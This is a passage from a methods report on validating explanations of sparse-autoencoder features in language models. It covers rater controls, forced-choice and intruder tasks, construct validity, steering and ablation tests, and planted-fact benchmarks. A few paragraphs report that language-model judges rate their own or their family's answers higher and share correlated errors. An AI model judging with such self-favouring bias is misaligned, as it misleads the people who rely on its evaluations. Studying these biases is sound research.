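| 2. Write explanations on one part of the data and score them on another | Rewarding an explanation for fitting quirks of a few examples | Argument |
| 3. Score them on a different corpus too | Mistaking a corpus's favourite topics for the feature's meaning | Experiments on features |
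| 4. Mix in random items and features with a known meaning | Mistaking a credulous rater for a perceptive one | Experiments on features |
| 5. Hide which items are which | Seeing more in the items that ought to be meaningful | Argument |
| 6. Allow "no pattern" as an answer | Inventing a pattern because the question demands one | Experiments on number series |
| 7. Ask for predictions | Approving whatever sounds plausible | Experiments on features |
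| 8. Include near-misses, which fit the explanation but leave the feature inactive | Passing explanations that are too broad | Experiments on features |
| 9. Take the scorer from a different model family than the explainer | Giving credit for associations that the two models share | Mixed, mostly from other tasks |

### Before the rating starts

Researchers who choose their rules after seeing the results can bias their findings towards the answer they hoped for without noticing. Decisions about whom to exclude are enough to leave plenty of room for this. Colin and colleagues excluded 19% of their participants under rules such as requiring at least four correct answers on five catch trials. In the experiment with covered patches, Zimmermann and colleagues set their exclusion rules before collecting data, including one that removed people who hardly varied which image they chose.

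A pattern found by searching data may be real, but it needs a test on new data. After looking at the data, Chen noticed that a simple rule about the number of marks could beat the language models on GPT-2's fuzzing tests. Chen then froze the rule, preregistered a test and ran it on 500 new latents. The rule scored 0.902, almost the same as its original 0.905, while the language models scored 0.844.

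Raters should also score explanations on text that was not used to write them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used separate sets of articles for writing and scoring, with about 500,000 tokens each. Scoring on a different corpus is a harder test because it can expose coincidences like the contracts that made the invented latent seem to track payments.

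*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores depend on the choice of text. In a small Pythia model, the average detection score barely changed across four corpora (0.66 to 0.69), but the scores of individual latents changed a lot. Stable differences between latents accounted for only 15% of the variation. When the researchers ranked latents by simulation score on two collections of general web text, the two top-ten lists overlapped no more than expected by chance. A latent for legal phrases may well score badly on computer code, but that kind of mismatch cannot explain why the rankings differed between two collections of general web text.

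Drawing new examples from the same corpus reshuffled the simulation scores as much as switching to a second corpus did. Researchers should therefore repeat the scoring on several random draws before attributing a low score to the second corpus. These checks also use up data. In the larger of the two models, requiring ten activating examples per latent cut the number of usable latents by 51%.

### What the raters see

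Random items measure a rater's false alarms, but measuring misses requires features with a known meaning. A rater who answers "no pattern" every time would look perfect on random items alone. Known features are harder to obtain, but researchers can use the output neurons of a classifier or assemble lists of passages that share a stated property.

Raters may be able to tell where an item came from even when its label is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that language models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and that hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. An item's layout can also reveal its source. Chen found that in 91% of the activating examples stored for 500 GPT-2 latents, the activity peaked on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token gave a correlation of 0.73 with the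 real activations. When Chen cut passages at random positions, the correlation fell to 0.003. Learned and random items should therefore go through the same code and have the same passage lengths and number of marks.

Language models invented far fewer rules for random numbers when they were given a "no pattern" option, but some models also chose that option when there was a real pattern. This is another reason to include features with a known meaning.

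Asking for predictions protects against explanations that merely sound right. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that the public site Neuronpedia labelled as tracking web development instructions. Text generated to fit this label did not activate the latent, but text generated from a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Another latent was labelled as tracking third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to promote its own explainer, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

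Near-misses, such as "Your rent is due on the first" for the explanation "deadlines for payment", make the predictions harder. To find hard cases, Delisle and Tan took passages that did not activate a latent but did activate another with a similar direction. They tested random samples of 100 latents from each of eight language models, using a score on which guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary inactive passages, standard SAEs averaged 0.79 across the models. With the harder passages, the average was 0.68, and every model scored lower. More than a third of the explanations' apparent advantage over guessing depended on easy comparisons.

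A test full of near-misses doesn't resemble ordinary text, so its score is a poor estimate of how often an explanation would be wrong in normal use. Researchers should report that score alongside one from representative passages.

### Choosing a scorer

Delisle and Tan tested whether a new way of training SAEs made the most important latents easier to explain. They had two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, each write explanations and test the other's. For GPT-2, the improvement was 0.257 when Qwen wrote the explanations and only 0.049 when Mistral did. The direction of the difference was the same in all eight language models, but trying only one arrangement would have given a poor idea of its size. Neither model scored its own explanations, so the experiment does not show how much separating the two jobs helps.

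Indirect evidence supports using different model families to write explanations and to rate them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, whoever built them.

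Switching to a rater from a different model family has limited benefit, because models from different families can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their errors. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

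If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For the study's main group of ten small judges, with ρ = 0.206, this gives about 3.5. Independence is not the same as accuracy, however. A majority of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 models whose votes carried more independent information.

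Using a scorer from another model family is an easy precaution, but that scorer may still share the explainer's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. In a feature study, the random items and known features can serve as these examples.

### Making raters choose

A yes-or-no rating depends on how much evidence the rater demands, and a forced choice largely removes this dependence. In a forced choice, the rater sees two sets of passages, one from a feature and one chosen at random, and has to say which is which. If the sets make impressions of strength x₁ and x₂, the rater attributes the stronger one to the feature. A credulous rater whose impressions are all stronger by b compares x₁ + b with x₂ + b, so b doesn't affect the choice.

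If the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, the expected share of correct choices is

Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the inverse of the function z. Anna and Ben, whose hit rates of 84% and 98% once made them look so different, would be right 92% and 93% of the time. Some raters prefer the first option or the one on the left, so the experimenter should randomise the order.

In the intruder task, people see six words and pick the one that does not belong. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) invented it in *Reading Tea Leaves* to test topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics. They shuffled a topic's five most probable words with one that was improbable in that topic. Most people easily pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. The intruder was always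 a common word in another topic, so people could not spot it just because it was rare.

In Chang and colleagues' study, eight people judged which word didn't belong in each set. One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight picked "taxis", although the program had put it in the topic. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes rating topics on a three-point scale as the conventional method. With that scale, the result would have depended on how strict each rater was about one odd word. Chang and colleagues also found that programs that were better at predicting new text often produced less coherent topics.

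*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the intruder task to latents. The rater sees four passages that activate a latent about equally strongly and one intruder that activates only other latents, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The intruder has random tokens marked, about as many as in the other passages. Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 56 latents from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. On one latent in seven, they were right less than 30% of the time.

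Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.85), although people mostly found them somewhat easier to interpret. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so this method needs a capable rater.

An intruder task tests whether passages belong together, but not whether an explanation correctly describes what they share. Blind matching, which psychologists used to check Rorschach interpretations, tests the explanation. The rater sees an explanation and, for example, five sets of new passages, one from the right feature and four from decoys, and picks the set that fits. If the explanation fits all five sets equally well, the rater will be right 20% of the time, and if it fits only the right set and one decoy, half the time. Decoys from similar features make the test stricter, as near-misses do.

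In the reverse design, with one set of passages and several explanations, the right explanation may win only because the decoys mislead the judge. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* addresses this by also testing the judge with no explanation. If the judge's prediction error is 0.50 with the right explanation, 0.60 with none and 0.90 with a decoy, the gap between the two explanations is 0.40. The right explanation lowered the error by only 0.10, and the decoy raised it by the other 0.30.

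Forced choice does not replace the random baseline, because an intruder would often stand out among a random direction's top sentences too.

### A worked study

In an invented study, Clara sees 300 lists in random order, each with ten passages, without knowing where each list came from. The lists are the top examples of 100 learned features, the top examples of 100 random directions, and 100 random sets of passages. She marks each list "pattern" or "no pattern".

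| Source of the list | "Pattern" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| Random directions | 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| Random input sets | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

Treating "pattern" as a hit for learned features and a false alarm for the others gives two comparisons:

learned features against random sets: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.7, c = 0

learned features against random directions: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) ≈ 0.6, c ≈ −0.5

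Clara did not become more lenient in the second comparison. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of item, and the random directions have moved that midpoint up. To find the margin of error for d′, we can calculate

SE² = H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n φ(z(F))²]

where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, n the number of items of each kind and φ the height of the normal curve. The 95% intervals, 1.96 standard errors either way, run from 1.3 to 2.1 for the first comparison and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. Clara can easily tell learned features from random text, but she finds them only moderately clearer than random directions. In a two-way choice between a feature and a random direction, she would be right about 66% of the time.

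David rates the same lists and gives similar answers. Emma and Farid also rate them, but both tend to report a pattern whenever a list mentions money, and such lists are equally common in all three groups.

| | Clara and David | Emma and Farid |
|---|---|---|
| "Pattern" for learned features | 80 and 78 | 70 and 70 |
| "Pattern" for random directions | 60 and 58 | 70 and 70 |
| "Pattern" for random input sets | 20 and 16 | 70 and 70 |
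| Same answer from both raters | 83% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| d′, learned features against random directions | 0.6 each | 0 each |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Two independent raters who each say "pattern" 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the lists, so for Emma and Farid

κ = (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.86

Emma and Farid's kappa is much higher than Clara and David's 0.65, and most researchers would consider it excellent. But Emma and Farid's answers contain no information about where a list came from. If a study used only learned features, readers could not tell from a high kappa whether its raters were like Clara and David or like Emma and Farid.

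### How many items?

To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a study needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items of each kind. If raters find a pattern in 80% of learned features, the numbers are:

| Rate for random directions | Difference | Items of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | about 80 |
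| 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 1,090 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many features. With 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 33 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Extra raters cannot make up for too few features, because each feature's own peculiarities affect everyone who rates it.

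Judging a single feature takes many trials with that feature. In an intruder task with five passages, a rater who guesses has a 4% chance of getting at least seven of 17 trials right, while a rater who can spot the intruder half the time has an 83% chance. If the rater's true rate is 35% instead of 50%, a study needs about 50 trials to distinguish it from guessing.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 24 to 54 trials for each of 141 latents from a model that predicts protein structure. It called a latent interpretable if accuracy was at least 50%, which a guesser would reach at most once in 1,000 attempts. Under a looser test at the 5% level, 61 latents passed, but about seven could pass by chance if none had any meaning.

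*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of human annotation as one of the main obstacles to intruder studies. In 2009, Chang and colleagues paid 7 to 15 cents for ten judgements. Colin and colleagues paid $2.75 for 40 trials plus practice and catch trials, or about 7 cents per trial. At that price, 17 trials on each of 1,000 latents would cost about $1,200 before fees. People can realistically rate only a sample of a large SAE's latents. Language models can rate the rest, and researchers can use the human-rated sample to check them.

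## What evidence beyond ratings can show that an explanation is right?

An explanation has stronger support if changing the feature has the predicted effect and does not affect other behaviour. Researchers should also learn something from the explanation that they could not have learned more easily, for example by reading the input. An explanation can be rated highly without meeting any of these conditions.

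### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, because no single fact settles how anxious a person is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how to check a test of such a trait. They called an assumed attribute such as anxiety a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. The idea came out of committee work on what to require of projective tests.

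In an invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The anxiety explanation becomes more plausible if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think after painful electric shocks (0.55). The ambition explanation becomes less plausible if the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims.

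*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two requirements for a measure. It should agree with different measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and it should not agree too closely with measures of other things (discriminant validity). One example uses data from 1934, in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The children had probably formed a general impression of each classmate, which influenced all four ratings.

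Incremental validity, which many projective tests lacked, is a third requirement. All three apply to features:

| Requirement for a psychological test | Equivalent for a feature labelled "politeness" |
|---|---|
| Agrees with different measures of the same trait | Amplifying the feature makes the model's text more polite |
| Differs from measures of other traits | The text's subject, accuracy and language stay the same |
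| Adds to what simpler sources provide | The feature reveals politeness better than reading the text does, or controls it better than asking the model to be polite |

Agreement between measures is better evidence for an explanation when the measures are as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a scale running between the two. Detection and fuzzing both test an explanation on inputs, often with the same scorer, so agreement between them is closer to reliability. Changing the feature and observing the model's output is a much more independent check.

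*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows a similar plan with a model of particle physics data. A latent associated with some property is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it passes tests on new events and comparisons with matched controls, and "causal" if changing it also affects a later part of the system as expected. A simple classifier trained on all the activations shows how well the latents should be able to perform. By contrast, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists measure construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

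### Does the feature change the output as predicted?

Researchers can amplify a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations (steering), or ablate it by setting its activity to zero. They first need to predict how the change will affect the output. An explanation such as "deadlines for payment" describes the inputs that activate the feature, but not its effect on the output. The feature might make the model write about payments, or it might only make a date more likely as the next word.

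*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations based on inputs with explanations based on outputs for about 12,000 SAE latents and neurons in four language models. The explainer wrote the input-based explanations from top-activating examples, as usual, and the output-based ones from a list of tokens that the feature promotes. To find these tokens, the researchers either amplified the feature on random text or applied the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token, directly to the feature's direction. The second method takes less computation.

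The researchers tested each explanation in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random, and a judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the explanation. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

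Input-based explanations usually did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by a wide margin. This is partly to be expected, since the output-based explanations came from the same kind of effect that the output test measures. Combining the two kinds of information generally worked best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the gain over the best single method was 6% to 10%.

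Even the best explanations often failed the output test. They passed about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its results, and 45% to 50% of the time for features inside the layers. Correcting these rates for guessing with the earlier formula gives scores of about 0.5 and 0.2.

A failure on the output test doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is wrong about the inputs. One feature was active on text about competition in business, but amplifying it promoted the idea of war. The two descriptions make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers also read both descriptions of 100 features whose explanations had passed both tests:

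| How the two descriptions compared | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Described different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The output-based one was more general | 23% |
| No clear relationship | 13% |

Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs for "dead" features, which no text in a dataset activates. The researchers activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those inside layers. However, they used about 1,600 prompts per feature and needed only one to work, so this is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it may seem.

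### Why activations cannot settle what a feature does

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that watching a network on ordinary text does not generally reveal what an intervention will do. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is 0 on all ordinary text. Two networks compute their outputs as

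F = x₁

G = x₁ + 5x₂

F and G give identical outputs on every ordinary text, so any score based only on such text will be the same for both. But raising x₂ by 1 raises G by 5 and has no effect on F. A researcher with access to the network can distinguish between them by calculating the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. The gradient is (1, 0) for F and (1, 5) for G.

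In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method had ranked as most important for the task barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but the overall pattern was similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when an ablation had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether it would raise or lower the output 91% to 97% of the time.

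A probe that used only the association between a latent's activity and the output made correct predictions in 17% to 35% of cases. Its accuracy can be below 50% because it may predict no change. The probe read only the last position in the text, so it could not predict the effect of ablating a latent that was active only at earlier positions.

### Does everything else stay the same?

An edit can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason if it also changes something else. Editing through an SAE carries this risk because the SAE does not rebuild the activations perfectly. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, the activations are

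h = b + Dz + e

where b is a constant, D holds the latents' directions, z their activity and e the part that the SAE misses. If a researcher changes z to z′ and puts b + Dz′ back into the network, the edit also deletes e. Using

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

keeps e and changes only what the researcher meant to change.

Researchers also need to check that an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The causal editing test that changed Paris's country to Japan included this check, but an SAE whose directions were kept near their random starting points did about as well on the test as a fully trained one.

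Even a clean and specific edit can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and others described this illusion in 2024. Suppose, for example, that a network represents a film review with three numbers, (a, b, c), and classifies the review as positive if 2b + c is above zero. Every positive review gives (1, 0, 1) and every negative one gives (−1, 0, −1). Since b is always 0, the classification depends on c. a also tracks sentiment, but it doesn't affect the classification.

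A researcher thinks that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents sentiment. Positive reviews score 0.71 on it and negative ones −0.71, so the explanation predicts the scores perfectly. To test whether the network uses v, the researcher takes a positive review and lowers its score on v to that of a negative one:

(1, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

Now 2b + c is −1, so the network classifies the review as negative, as the researcher predicted. But v does not include c. The edit changed b, which does not affect the verdict for real reviews. Giving the positive review the negative review's value of only a or only b would have had no effect, so testing the parts of the direction separately would have exposed the problem.

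A feature can also matter even if the model works without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablating a component may change nothing because another part of the network compensates. For reasons like these, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence about how a network works. For stronger evidence, they also want researchers to test alternative routes through the network.

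### Interventions need baselines too

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will change its output, so researchers have to compare steering with a "politeness" feature against steering in random directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights, so experiments that intervene on a model still need a baseline.

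Choosing the strength of the random push is difficult because pushes of equal length can have very different effects. In the Turkish example, the edit that barely changed the answer was four times as long as the one that changed it substantially. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength until each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but a direction that normally has little effect may need such a strong push that the model writes nonsense, which a judge can easily reject. It would help to report results for both equal lengths and equal effects.

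Their output test also compared features only with other features, so it shows whether an explanation fits one feature better than another, but not whether learned features steer better than random directions.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

More interpretable SAEs steer somewhat better on average. The rank correlation of about 0.30 that Wang and colleagues found between explanation scores and steering performance across 90 SAEs has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the two scores put a fraction

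(1 + τ) / 2

of all pairs in the same order, which is about 65% here. Someone choosing between two SAEs by their explanation scores would pick the better one for steering about two times out of three.

A language model rated how well the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings and ranged from 0 to 2. A feature that forces its concept into every sentence but ruins the text therefore scores badly.

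The relationship depended on how many latents were active at once:

| Active latents per token (approximate) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the first of these is clearly different from zero, since each row is based on just 15 SAEs. The SAEs came from three language models, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the models.

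Choosing features by their effect on the output made more difference. Without selection, the average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on the language model. When the researchers selected features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, the average rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of this gain may be selection bias, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

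Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. They correlated explanation scores with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering scores. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among features that steer well. They also compared whole SAEs, so their results cannot show whether a well-explained feature steers better than a poorly explained one from the same SAE.

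### Does an explanation add anything to the input?

Some methods describe a single activation instead of a feature. They insert the activation from the model under study into a second language model, which then answers questions about it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the answers reveal more than the second model could infer from the original text.

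The researchers used questions from earlier studies of these methods, such as what currency a country uses. One method, LIT, trains the second model to answer questions about activations, while the other, Patchscopes, needs no training here. For comparison, they gave a model only the text and the question.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy with Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
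| Activations, using LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, using Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither method did better than reading the text. With Llama, LIT did significantly better on two of the six kinds of question, both about athletes, and significantly worse on one about food.

The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. The activations evidently contain enough of the text for a second model to answer from its own general knowledge. This doesn't prove that LIT answers the same way, but these questions can't rule it out.

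SAE latents need a similar comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answered. Steering with SAE latents scored 42.3, while a simpler method, which steers along the difference between average activations, scored 84.5. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. Such tests also don't measure one advantage of SAEs, which is that they can suggest properties nobody had thought to look for, whereas a researcher has to name a property before comparing averages.

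### Tests with a known answer

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew a feature's true meaning. One way they can know it is by building artificial activations from features they choose. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. To make the data more realistic, they let some features occur together and arranged others in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could be active only if "dog" was. None of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, and one rebuilt the activations well without learning the true features.

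The researchers call this a lower-bound test. The data follow the assumption behind SAEs that features are directions and activations are sums of them. An SAE that fails on these data is unlikely to work in a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there if the real features take some other form.

Artificial activations also cannot test explanation scores directly, because they have no text to explain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked these scores on SAEs from a real model instead. Scoring the same SAE five times gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the score is repeatable. But among SAEs that differed in only one setting, chance differences between training runs and between stages of training affected the score more than the setting did. So a repeatable score may not show which of two similar SAEs is better, and neither check shows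 whether the score is valid.

A latent may closely match a feature's direction but fail to detect the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a poorly trained SAE, each feature had a latent that closely matched its direction, but 17 of these 22 latents were never active when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 failed in this way.

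A latent can count as a match for a feature it doesn't detect when a network stores two features in opposite directions, d and −d. The usual measure of similarity ignores the sign, so a latent with direction d matches both features. But its activity cannot be negative, so it detects only one of them. A researcher could still steer the other feature by subtracting d. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal found matching latents for seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to show how common the problem is in real models.

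Oikarinen and colleagues compared explanation scores using the output neurons of an image classifier, which also have known meanings. But these neurons are trained to match human categories such as "goldfish", and hidden neurons and latents are not. A method that labels output neurons correctly may therefore still give a hidden feature a meaning it doesn't have.

Researchers can also plant something in a model by training it on facts that they made up. Li and colleagues did this with invented people, giving each one a country, a favourite food and other attributes. They trained the model under study on these facts but not the second model that answered questions about its activations. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names. In another, the researchers shuffled them, and in a third, both the people and their attributes were fantasy. The table shows accuracy on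 questions about the person's country:

| Planted facts | Text alone | Activations, using LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

Without the other two rows, the 72% would have suggested that LIT was successfully reading the model's internal states. LIT was apparently guessing from the names, and it may have beaten the text-only model partly because training had taught it to give short answers.

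The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the second model knew the fantasy facts and the model under study did not. LIT still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest figures but is less likely to explain the highest. The second model was probably reporting its own knowledge.

The zeros in the table are harder to interpret because the activations that LIT received may not have contained the planted facts in a usable form, even though the model under study had learned them. A simple classifier trained to read the fantasy facts from activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Planting a fact ensures that the model has learned it, but doesn't show where or how the model represents it. Planted features would test explanations better if researchers also controlled which direction represented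 each one, but the model would then be less like an ordinarily trained one.
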